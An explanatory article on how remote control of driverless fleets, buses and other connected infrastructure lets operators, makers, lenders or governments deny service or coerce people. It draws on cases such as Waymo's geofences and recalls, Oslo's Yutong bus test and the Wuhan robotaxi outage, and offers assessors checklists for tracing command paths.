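# Control over autonomous vehicles, power grids and logistics as a means of concentrating power

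## What central control over self-running infrastructure is

Central control over self-running infrastructure is one organisation's ability to remotely command many vehicles, power devices or freight machines that work without an on-site operator. A driverless taxi firm can keep its whole fleet off a street by editing a map, whereas a firm that employs drivers can only ask them to avoid it, and some will go there anyway. Solar panels, batteries, cranes and tractors increasingly run on software that someone can change in a similar way. People who need these machines for travel, electricity or supplies therefore depend on whoever can stop them.

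Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provided a small example of this control in Los Angeles in June 2025. People set fire to several of its cars during downtown protests against federal immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reports that the company then disabled its cars' ability to drive into downtown but kept running elsewhere in the city. CBS News' *Waymo expands car service suspension ahead of weekend protests in LA* (2025) reports that it paused service across Los Angeles later that week, ahead of the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. Waymo said it had left downtown out of caution and did not believe that anyone had deliberately targeted its vehicles. Neither account suggests that it wanted to keep people from protesting. Still, people who had counted on a Waymo to get downtown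 that week could not take one, and there was no driver who could decide to go there anyway. The loss was minor because they could get there in other ways, but it would be serious in a city where one fleet carried most of the traffic.

### The terms

Autonomous infrastructure means vehicles, power equipment, machines and freight systems that work largely without a human operator on site. Its controller is anyone who can give it commands it will carry out, whether or not they have the right to. An operator, a manufacturer, a government or an intruder is a controller if they have working access.

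A command path is the chain of people, servers, networks and devices that carries an order to a machine. For the downtown closure, the path would run roughly from a manager to the staff who edit the map, then to the company's servers, across a mobile network and into the computer in each car. At every link, someone may be able to issue, change or block an order. Some orders travel as an over-the-air update, a software change sent over a wireless network. The Los Angeles order amounted to a geofence, a boundary in software that a vehicle must stay inside or outside. Immobilisation goes further, using a command to make a vehicle unable to move. In electricity, much of the attention is on the inverter, the device that converts current from solar panels or batteries into the form the grid uses.

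Denial means withholding transport, power or a network connection from people who depend on it. Selective denial means cutting off chosen people, groups or places while others keep the service. Coercion means getting people to do something by threatening or imposing a penalty that ends if they comply.

A controller has less power when people have a substitute, another way to travel, get electricity or move goods that the controller does not command. It also has less power when the machine has a local override, a control on the machine itself that works without the controller's consent. A car's steering wheel is a local override only if the driver can still drive the car after the controller has ordered it to stop.

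A machine can be automated without being centrally controlled. In 2026, posts on social media warned that an American measure against drunk driving would put "kill switches" in new cars from 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, replied that the government would not turn off anyone's car remotely, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) also rejected the rumour. A sensor can keep a drunk driver's car from starting without an outside command. An assessor would still want to know who can change the sensor's software after the car is sold.

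### Four uses of control

Any command that stops a service disrupts the lives of the people who use it. The disruption is coercive only if someone makes a demand, and the target knows of the demand and believes that giving in will end the disruption.

The bluntest use of control is to withdraw a service from everyone. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force. For riders this was only disruption, because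 nobody demanded anything of them. For Waymo it was coercion by the definition above, because the department will lift the ban once the company shows that it has corrected the fault. Much lawful regulation works this way, and calling it coercion doesn't imply that the demand is fair or unfair.

Total withdrawal of a service is a poor way to put pressure on individuals, because everyone loses the service, including the controller's friends and paying customers. It is better suited to a dispute with a body responsible for the whole public, such as a city council that badly wants the service back.

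Immobilising a vehicle strands the person inside and can also block other people. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked parking for hours, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026). Cars stopped on command would cause the same kind of obstruction, including for people who had never used the service.

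Ordinary car loans provide the plainest case of coercion by immobilisation, and they involve no driverless technology. American lenders sometimes require borrowers to have a starter-interrupt device in the car. insideARM's *CFPB Focuses on Junk Fees, Credit Reporting, and COVID-19 Relief Funds* explains that the device interferes with driving when the loan company activates it, either by beeping as a warning or by disabling the car. The lender can threaten borrowers with the beep, penalise them by disabling the car, and stop both when they pay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, counted some uses of such devices among unfair or deceptive practices in its *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022). It also sued USASF Servicing. State AG Report's *CFPB Sues Auto-Loan Servicer for Alleged "Kill Switch" Activation* summarises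 the complaint, which alleges that the company erroneously disabled cars 7,500 times, issued more than 71,000 erroneous warnings, and used the devices even on borrowers who were not in default. Disabling the car of a borrower who has missed no payment serves no coercive purpose, because the borrower has nothing to comply with, but it still disrupts that person's life.

Denying autonomous vehicle service in selected areas is already routine in San Francisco. For Fleet Week in October 2026, the city's transport agency kept Waymo and its rival Zoox out of a large part of the Marina and the Embarcadero and all of the Presidio. According to *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026), Waymo could not pick up or drop off riders north of Lombard Street in the Marina or north of Francisco Street near the Wharf. The geofence applied equally to all riders, and the city ran extra public transport.

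An operator could use much the same machinery to deny service to chosen people. If it takes bookings through personal accounts, it can refuse one account about as easily as one street. It could also exclude people by setting a price that only some will pay. Of the four uses, this one is best suited to coercion, because the controller keeps earning from everyone else, most of the public has no reason to complain, and the people cut off can see from their neighbours' service that their own could quickly be restored.

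A controller can also direct machines to act. In July 2026 Waymo contacted police in San Mateo, California, about two 15-year-olds in one of its cars. Police said the pair were drinking and shooting water beads into the street. The company remotely forced the car into a parking lot, where officers detained them, according to ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026). Police also said that a caller had reported a "firearm" and that Waymo had disabled the vehicle, according to Neuman (2026) in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. The doors were not locked and the teenagers could have walked away, but Waymo had still used the car to hand them over. Nobody made a demand of them, so this was closer to force than to coercion. However, a controller known to do such things can make credible threats.

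### Who the controller can be

The operating company has the most immediate control, because it sends the machines their instructions all day. It has power over riders because they depend on it, and over a city because the city wants to keep the service. The city and the company usually bargain. For example, the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street* describes an agreement between the city and the companies that lets Waymo carry passengers on the street from 9am to 4pm and from 7pm to 6am, with seven loading zones. Such bargaining is harmless while the city can do without the company. If it no longer can, it has to make concessions to get the company's consent.

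A manufacturer may still be able to send commands to its equipment long after the sale, because it writes the software updates. The owner of a bus fleet or a solar farm then possesses the equipment, but the manufacturer decides what software it runs. The manufacturer can exploit that position without shutting anything down, by withholding a repair or making an update conditional on new terms. Lenders can gain similar control by requiring borrowers to install a device that provides it.

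Domestic governments can control infrastructure through companies that can already send it commands. In both the California freeway ban and the Fleet Week geofence, an agency made the decision and the companies' systems carried it out. This extends a government's reach without requiring it to hire people to staff barriers, but it can also make it hard to say who is accountable. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six surveillance, policing and military AI systems in countries from the United States to China. It found that systems under central executive direction often escape formal oversight, while systems split among several bodies dilute accountability. None of the six was a vehicle fleet or a power grid, but responsibility is also split when an agency requests a geofence and a company applies it.

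A foreign government acting through a supplier must first get the supplier to obey. If it can do so by law or pressure, it gains power over people who live outside its territory and cannot vote or go to court there. The threat of a shutdown may be enough if the other country's leaders believe one could happen in a crisis.

An intruder has access without any right to it, and can easily disrupt the service for as long as that access lasts. Coercion is harder, because the victim has to believe that the intruder can and will restore the service, while engineers are trying to shut the intruder out.

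### How people judge this power

An essay from around 2018 in The Conversation warns that driverless cars will end the private, anonymous car journey and let authorities reroute people, close roads to them or shut their cars down. A dictatorship could stop someone going to a demonstration or to church. The essay also predicted that controllers could send passengers "directly to a police station". The San Mateo case came fairly close to that, though it followed a report of gunfire and the doors were unlocked. *Self-driving cars offer huge benefits—but have a dark side*, a March 2018 leader in The Economist, is warmer about the technology but shares the worry. It argues that road charges that vary by time and place could bring cheap rides to poor districts, but that authoritarian governments could use the same charges for social control.

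Other critics distrust the companies more. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, asks what recourse a passenger would have if Google refused a ride to a shooting range. It cites no such refusal and argues from what it sees as political bias in Google's other products. It proposes a legal right to travel in a human-driven vehicle, which in the terms above is a right to keep a substitute.

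Security officials focus on the control that foreign suppliers could exert. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, raised the possibility that someone in Beijing could disable large numbers of Chinese-made connected cars on American roads at once, and her department later restricted Chinese vehicle software. The concern applies even to a supplier that has never misused its ability to send software updates, because a buyer cannot know whether it will do so in the future.

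Regulators see remote control as a safety tool that they would be reckless to give up. Jonathan Groveman of California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entry into active work zones. Viktoriya Wise, San Francisco's director of streets, said that the Fleet Week limits were based on "lessons learned" from the Fourth of July. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at big events. The regulators' argument is hard to dismiss, because a police officer can wave a human driver away from a fire and a driverless car needs some equivalent. Remote updates also fix faults across a fleet without anyone having to visit each vehicle. On a grid,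 supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so an operator with many small solar plants needs some way to turn them down.

Sceptics reply that states could always do these things. Their best examples come from The Economist, which draws the opposite conclusion. It recalls that Robert Moses, the New York planner, reputedly built low parkway bridges to keep out buses and the poor black passengers who rode them, and that China already kept some people off trains. Historians dispute the bridge story, but police can undoubtedly close a road. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Neuman interviewed, makes a related point about surveillance by comparing a robotaxi's cameras to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror.

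Sania and colleagues take a position between the sceptics and the critics, and it is the most persuasive of the lot: AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices, but they can extend their reach, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable. A roadblock takes officers, who get tired and sometimes refuse. A geofence can stay up for a year at almost no cost. How much that changes depends on the particular system, and an assessor can find out by asking these questions in order:

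1. Who can give these machines commands they will obey, and along what path?
2. How many machines can one decision, update or fault reach?
3. What would a shutdown stop, for whom and for how long, once people have turned to their substitutes?
4. Would the people affected do what the controller wants, or would they hold out?
5. Who along the command path could refuse the order, and does the machine have a local override?
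6. Which technical, legal and ownership limits would reduce the controller's power while keeping the emergency uses?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If nobody outside the building can command a machine, the other questions about remote control don't need to be asked. If good substitutes exist, a threat to withhold the service has little effect.

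## Finding who can stop or redirect a vehicle from afar

An assessor finds out who can stop a vehicle remotely by tracing a command from the person who authorises it to the part of the vehicle that carries it out. When a carmaker disables a stolen car, for example, an employee authorises the command, a company server issues it, a mobile network carries it, the car's modem receives it, an internal gateway lets it through and a control unit acts on it.

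### How a command reaches a vehicle

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), written by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that makers may disable a stolen car only with a clear legal basis, the owner's consent and the cooperation of local authorities. The car cannot check whether these conditions are met. At most, it checks that the message comes from a server it trusts, so an order to disable it works even without a police report.

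The server keeps the record of who may command which vehicle. The same platform typically sends software updates and commands to lock, unlock, start or stop. It takes requests from owners' phone apps and from business partners, which gives many people access to it. In 2024 a security researcher showed that a licence plate number was enough to unlock a Kia, start its engine or disable its starter through the maker's own website or app. The attack went through the company's systems, so even a close inspection of the car would not have revealed the weakness.

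The mobile network operator can cut a vehicle's connection but cannot easily forge an order if the messages are properly encrypted. The vehicle's SIM card determines which operator that is, and whoever holds the contract for the card can cancel it.

The modem, often part of the telematics unit, is the vehicle's end of the connection. A gateway should sit behind it, a computer that decides which messages may pass from the connected systems to those that drive the vehicle. A good gateway limits what someone can do with a hijacked modem, but researchers have got past several. In 2015 two researchers remotely affected a car's steering and brakes, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2023 another team got from a popular model's Bluetooth connection past the gateway to the internal networks.

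The last link is the control unit that acts on the order, for example by cutting power to the motor or keeping the starter from turning.

A vehicle can have several such paths. Indstøy and Tjomsland tested the security of a Chinese electric car and two buses. In *Lion Cage*, their presentation of the tests, they say that a modern electric vehicle contains 200 to 300 computers and that some bought-in components update their own software over the air. A component supplier may therefore be able to control a vehicle without the carmaker's involvement. The NIS Cooperation Group assessed 107 risks, and the 14 it ranked highest include a hostile state forcing a component supplier to tamper with its products.

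### What each command needs from the vehicle

Some remote commands work even on an old car with a cheap add-on, while others work only on a car that drives itself.

| Command | What the vehicle must have | What the person on board can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent starting | A modem that works while parked, and a relay or software lock on the starter or power-up | Finish the current trip, but not begin another |
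| Slow down | Electronic control of engine or motor power that accepts outside orders while moving | Steer and brake |
| Immobilise | Remote access to the power supply, motor or brakes | Get out, and perhaps push or tow the vehicle |
| Geofence | Positioning, a map, and software that refuses a route or triggers one of the commands above | Drive on, if the boundary only sets off an alert |
| Remote assistance to a driverless car | Automated driving, cameras and a live two-way connection | Ask to be let out, or use an emergency control if there is one |

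In remote assistance, a driverless car that cannot make sense of a blocked lane sends pictures to a person in an office, who suggests a way round, and the car then steers itself. In remote driving, the person works the steering and brakes directly, which also requires a connection fast and reliable enough to steer by.

Redirecting a vehicle is much harder than stopping it, unless it already drives itself. Waymo could send a car carrying two teenagers into a car park because the car was driving itself. Someone with remote access to an ordinary bus can usually do no more than immobilise it.

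### Remote stopping already on the market

Carmakers openly sell remote stopping as protection against theft. The NIS Cooperation Group lists services from Stellantis, Ford, Volvo, Nissan and BMW. The Stellantis service can disable the engine once the car has stopped, Nissan's can prevent the car from starting, and Ford's disables some of the vehicle's features. OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service, can slow a stolen car while it is moving. After police confirm that they can see the car, an OnStar employee sends a signal that reduces engine power but leaves the steering and brakes working.

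These services show that remote commands to vehicles work, and the safeguards around them are mostly procedural. According to the same assessment, research had uncovered further controls, held by makers or by the firms that run their connected services, that no public description mentioned. It describes abuse by a maker as unlikely because the maker would face heavy reputational damage and legal consequences. That is a fair reason not to worry much about Volvo, but a much weaker one for a company whose government can order it to act.

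Starter-interrupt devices give lenders a separate way to immobilize a car remotely. A dealer or lender installs them after the car leaves the factory, and they have their own connection, so someone who asks only the carmaker will not learn of them. Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg of The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American vehicles had one. Borrowers told the reporters that they had missed their children's medical appointments and been stranded in places where they felt unsafe. Some said the device had activated while they waited at traffic lights, and one woman in Nevada said her car shut down on the freeway. A device that only prevents starting should not be able to shut down a moving car, so either the wiring was wrong or the device did more than its name suggests.

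The CFPB alleged that USASF Servicing wrongfully disabled drivers' cars. This can happen without an intruder, because a car with a remote disabling device cannot check whether its driver has paid.

An intruder can use the same device. In Austin, Texas, in 2010, more than 100 customers of one car dealership found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop honking. Kevin Poulsen reported in Wired that police arrested a recently laid-off employee, who had allegedly logged in to the dealer's system with a colleague's password after his own account was closed. This method required no skill in hacking cars, and an assessment of only the vehicle's electronics would miss it.

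### The Oslo bus test

The most useful public example of tracing remote access to a vehicle comes from Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus. In August 2025 it had two of its electric buses examined inside a mine at Sandvika, outside the city, where rock blocked outside signals. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. According to Bus-News, the experts Tor Indstøy of Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms company, and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway supported the test. They had already spent two and a half years collecting data from Indstøy's own car, a Chinese NIO, and concluded that its security was so poor that anyone could use it to sabotage traffic.

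They looked at whether someone could stop the buses remotely, or threaten to, and whether the cameras could serve as a mobile surveillance network. Indstøy and Tjomsland found that the VDL's critical functions were isolated from the internet, so it could not be stopped remotely. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* adds that the VDL cannot take over-the-air updates at all. The Yutong can, and its maker has direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. This access runs over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and extends to the control system for battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable.

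The words "in theory" matter because Ruter established that the access existed but did not report that anyone had used it to stop a bus. Nobody could drive the bus remotely. The Associated Press quoted Movia, a Danish transport company, as saying the Norwegian advisers had shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is consistent with Ruter's finding if taking control means driving, because a bus that nobody can steer remotely can still have its power cut remotely.

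Ruter first said that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) says that they transmit images through a retrofitted system that sends them only to the bus operators. The testers' slides match the later account for the interior cameras but describe the exterior ones as isolated.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. In two written statements reported in Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, a German trade magazine's critical account of the affair, Yutong added that it tells customers what each update contains and waits for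 their consent. It also cited its certificate under UN Regulation 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates.

Most of this does not address Ruter's finding. A bus with untouched steering and brakes still cannot run without power, and the testers said the maker could reach the power supply. Yutong's claim about what updates affect does contradict the testers, but they had examined the bus. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that a British investigation later agreed that remote disabling was technically possible. Customer consent is a real barrier only if the bus itself rejects software that the customer has not approved. If the check runs on Yutong's server, Yutong can skip it. The certificate covers the maker's procedures, and the NIS Cooperation Group notes that the maker itself verifies what an update contains.

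Yutong's defenders have a better argument about the choice of buses. Nahverkehrspraxis complained that testing a new connected bus alongside an older one without the feature does not show how Yutong compares with a modern European rival. Ruter answered that the two represent the range of its fleet. That is reasonable for a company checking its own buses, but the test does not support a conclusion about Chinese buses in general. The Norwegian transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) agrees. Its consultation paper on bus purchasing, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), says that the weakness can affect all types of modern bus, electric or not. The ministry thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to launch a direct cyberattack on their own country's brands, but it does not rule out attacks on the bus fleet.

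#### The countermeasures and what they cost

The Yutong turned out to be easy to isolate. Its systems are only loosely connected to one another, and the critical ones have a single way out to the internet. Ruter could therefore take several steps:

- **Removing the SIM card** cuts the connection at once. Yutong says that the bus still runs normally without it. Particle.news' *Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test*, an automated news summary, says that Ruter did this and lost GPS, passenger information and communications on the affected buses. Ruter's own accounts don't confirm it. Both claims could be true, since a bus can drive perfectly well while its control room has no idea where it is.
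- **Delaying incoming signals** lets staff look at an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter had this working by June 2026. The price is that urgent security fixes may also arrive late, and inspection helps only if staff can read what they have caught. In the NIO test, 70% of the data packets were heavily encrypted in an unknown protocol.
- **A firewall under local control** would filter messages permanently. Ruter was still developing one in June 2026.
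- **Stricter purchasing requirements** apply to future buses and do nothing for those already on the road.

Ruter gives no prices for these fixes. In August 2026 the ministry wrote that too little was known to judge whether technical changes to the buses were possible or sensible, and that it could not easily estimate the cost of new purchasing requirements. A buyer elsewhere should ask for quotations rather than assume that Ruter's fixes are cheap because they sound simple.

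These safeguards may also stop working. Indstøy and Tjomsland expect cameras, controls and internet connections to become so integrated that nobody can isolate them as driver assistance and autonomy develop. A driverless bus needs much of what Ruter is now cutting off. Singapore uses a simpler safeguard. Its transport minister told parliament that authorised staff must update the software of its public buses on site, using a physical cable.

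### Telling an on-board function from a remote one

The American dispute over drunk-driving technology is a good exercise because many people have mistaken a sensor for a remote switch. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require technology in new cars that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The sensor might measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, or monitor how the person drives.

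Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, leads the opposition and calls the technology a kill switch. His main objection is that the car itself would assess the driver, and anyone wrongly classed as drunk would have nobody to appeal to at the roadside. This objection applies even if the car has no remote connection. If a sensor wrongly blocked just one start in 10,000, it would still wrongly block 200 starts a day among a million cars started twice daily. Others fear that police or government would get access to the data or control of the switch.

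Safety groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving reply that the law calls for a passive system inside the car and gives no outsider the power to stop the car. They also point to the lives the technology could save. The law cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that it could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

The safety groups are right that the system is not a remote switch, since the decision runs from a sensor to a control unit in the same car without passing through a server or mobile network. Massie's complaint about error still stands, as does a smaller worry about remote control. The law would put a control unit in every new car that can prevent it from starting, which is the last component a remote command would need. If that unit also accepts messages through the gateway, or if an over-the-air update can change what triggers it, the maker has a remote path.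 The law neither requires nor forbids such a connection.

An assessor can find out whether the function works on board by disconnecting the car's modem and testing whether the car still blocks a drunk driver. The assessor can then reconnect the modem and test whether any message or update can make the car block a sober driver, since a function that works on board can still be open to remote control.

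No car has to have the technology yet. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024, before proposing a rule, and missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final one. Carmakers get at least two years to comply once a final rule exists, so the warnings about 2027 were wrong. In November 2023, the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against Massie's attempt to block funding for the measure.

### A checklist for tracing command paths

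An assessor can work through these steps for each vehicle model, starting with the vehicle and going outwards:

1. List every modem, SIM card and other wireless connection on the vehicle, including any that a dealer, lender, insurer or fleet manager added after the sale.
2. For each one, find out who holds the network contract and which company's server it talks to.
3. Establish which control units each connection can reach, and what the gateway blocks. Have an independent tester confirm this on an actual vehicle.
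4. Write down each command the vehicle will obey, and whether it obeys while moving, while parked or both.
5. Name the people and accounts that can send those commands, at the maker, its suppliers, the operator and the lender. Check that former employees' access has ended and that nobody shares passwords.
6. Find out which governments can legally compel any of those companies to act.
7. Disconnect the vehicle and record what stops working, for the driver and for the control room.
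8. Repeat the test after major software updates, which can open a path that was closed before.

The most common mistake is to accept a supplier's assurance instead of carrying out the third step. Yutong's statements were detailed and may have been sincere, but a buyer who read only those would not have known about the access to the power supply. A buyer should ask for the wiring diagram and permission to test, and record any refusal as a finding.

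Checking only products from a suspect country can miss other vehicles that can be accessed remotely. Norway's ministry warns that buses from friendly countries may contain parts from elsewhere, and Sustainable Bus points out that the new Mercedes eIntouro also takes over-the-air updates. A vehicle's origin affects how likely someone is to misuse remote access, but it is a poor guide to whether that access exists.

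Assessors also make the mistake of assuming that one tested vehicle represents the whole fleet. AFP's *Chinese buses have major security flaw, says Oslo operator* (2025) reported that Ruter had roughly 300 Chinese electric buses, and that it was unclear whether any of them had the flaw found in the test bus. Singapore's transport authority says its 20 Yutongs have no over-the-air capability. Buses of the same make can differ, so an assessor has to check the model, the year and the equipment each buyer ordered.

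## How one decision, update or fault reaches a whole fleet

After tracing a command path to one vehicle, an assessor needs to find out how many others the same order would reach. In a driverless fleet it would often reach all of them, because every car runs the same software. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area made the same mistake, driving between the cones that closed off a freeway lane and into active construction. The next day the company's Field Safety Committee, which could change where thousands of cars drove, restricted freeway driving, according to Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

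### How an update gets to the cars

A computer called a build server combines many small changes by many engineers into one software update. A colleague normally has to approve each change, but anyone who controls the build server may be able to alter the update afterwards, and every car would then get the altered version.

Testers run the package in simulation, often on recorded journeys, and then in real cars with a specialist behind the wheel. A manager or committee decides whether it is good enough to release. That decision also affects every car, and the tests catch only the problems they cover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a fault in how Waymos responded to school buses to software first released on 20 August 2025. In September one car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo began releasing a correction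 on 5 November, 11 weeks after the faulty version, and all the cars had it by 17 November. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had failed, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Once a package has passed its tests, the maker adds a digital signature. A program first reduces the package to a short number, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. The maker then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Each car uses a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and rejects any package that fails the check. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this package, but not that the package is safe or that the signer had a good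 reason to send it. Anyone who can use the secret key, including a thief, can make software that every car will accept.

A release server then offers the package to the cars. Makers usually start with a few cars and watch for trouble before adding more, but this step is a safeguard only if nobody can skip it. The server keeps a list of which car should get which version. Someone who can edit that list can send an update to the whole fleet at once, or only to the cars that serve one district.

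The car typically downloads the update into spare storage while the old version keeps running, then switches over when parked. The owner of a private car can often postpone the update, but robotaxi passengers have no say. Waymo's June 2026 recall report says it had no owners or dealers to notify because it owns all the affected vehicles.

If the new version fails to start, a well-designed car goes back to the old one automatically. The operator can also order the whole fleet back. However, many systems refuse old versions so that an attacker cannot reinstall one with a known weakness, and the maker decides which versions are too old. If an update breaks the modem or the updating program, the car can no longer receive an order to return to the old version, and a technician has to visit it. In November 2023 Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, sent some customers the wrong software build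 with the wrong security certificates, which its software chief called a "fat finger" mistake. The cars could still drive, but their main screens stopped working, and the company warned at first that some might need a physical repair.

Operators can also change a fleet's behaviour without replacing its driving software, by editing the map or the limits on where, when and in what weather the cars may drive. In May 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymos that might slow down and then drive into standing water. As an interim fix, Waymo changed the maps and operating limits across the affected fleet. Such changes are usually quicker than a new software release and may go through less testing. Waymo's closures during the Los Angeles protests were also changes to where its cars could go. Editing maps or limits is likely to be the easiest way for a controller to deny service, and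 an assessor who asks only about software updates will miss it.

### Why a driverless car may stop in the road

A driverless car that loses its connection to the operator's servers could often keep driving, because its own computer does the steering and braking. It relies on the servers for bookings, map changes, monitoring and remote assistance. An operator may still program the car to stop when the connection fails, because nobody can then watch it, help it past an obstacle or talk to the passenger.

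*Minimal risk condition* is the engineering term for the safest state a car can reach when it cannot finish its journey. Ideally the car parks at the roadside, but that requires a space, a gap in the traffic and reliable sensors. A car that loses one camera may still be able to pull over without it. But if the software cannot identify the fault, the readings it would use to change lanes may be wrong, and braking in the lane can be safer. This rule is defensible for one car, but a hundred cars following it at once block the roads, including for the staff sent to move them.

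A fleet can also stall while its servers are working. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco at the end of 2025 left Waymos stalled in traffic. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. A remote team sized for normal demand can be far too small when many cars need help at the same time for the same reason.

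If a fleet's cars are designed to stop when they lose contact with the server, a controller can stop them all by switching off the server, without sending any command. A cloud provider or mobile network could do the same by cutting the connection.

### The Wuhan failure

The clearest failure of this kind was at Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, on 31 March 2026. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57pm that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but several people were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police.

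*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Lu describes calling customer service repeatedly without an answer while the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Baidu offered Lu two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each. Nobody was injured in the outage, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

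The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a vague term, while they were still investigating the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's servers, because a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many at once. The automated voice message Lu heard fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. Zhu was an outside expert commenting soon after the event, so his explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. He also said the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in live lanes.

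Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan as of late 2024, according to Caixin Global. If the police officer's minimum is close to the real number, about a tenth of the fleet stopped, or less if the fleet had grown since. The other cars may have been parked, or may have depended on a different server or software version. When a fleet is divided among independent servers, one part can fail while the others keep running. A city considering a robotaxi permit should therefore ask how many cars could stop if any one server, network or software version failed.

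Apollo Go's customer service soon said that operations in Wuhan had resumed. China later suspended new permits for driverless cars. The suspension limits how many more vehicles a future failure could affect, but it does not by itself change how the cars already on the road respond to a failure.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's cars stopped driving on American freeways twice in 2026, and both times the company decided how far the withdrawal went. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. A committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it dealt with closures, but incidents followed in the Bay Area in May.

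On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Between 16 and 29 June, all the recalled vehicles that could run driverless received new software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. According to Waymo's filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but Bay Area riders waited longer. On 30 July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) still described the return there as days away.

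The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November California imposed its freeway ban by changing Waymo's permit, citing the repeated entries into work zones.

Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere on the same day. They had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cars outside California ran the same driving software, so a fault found near San Francisco was a good reason to worry about them too. When a fleet is this uniform, one state's finding can change where cars go in states whose regulators have made no decision. The order became public only on 17 November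 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), six days after the rides stopped.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet:

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, construction zones | 3,871 | Cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed | New software on all driverless cars by 29 June, but similar incidents followed |
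| November, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving | Still in development on 30 November |
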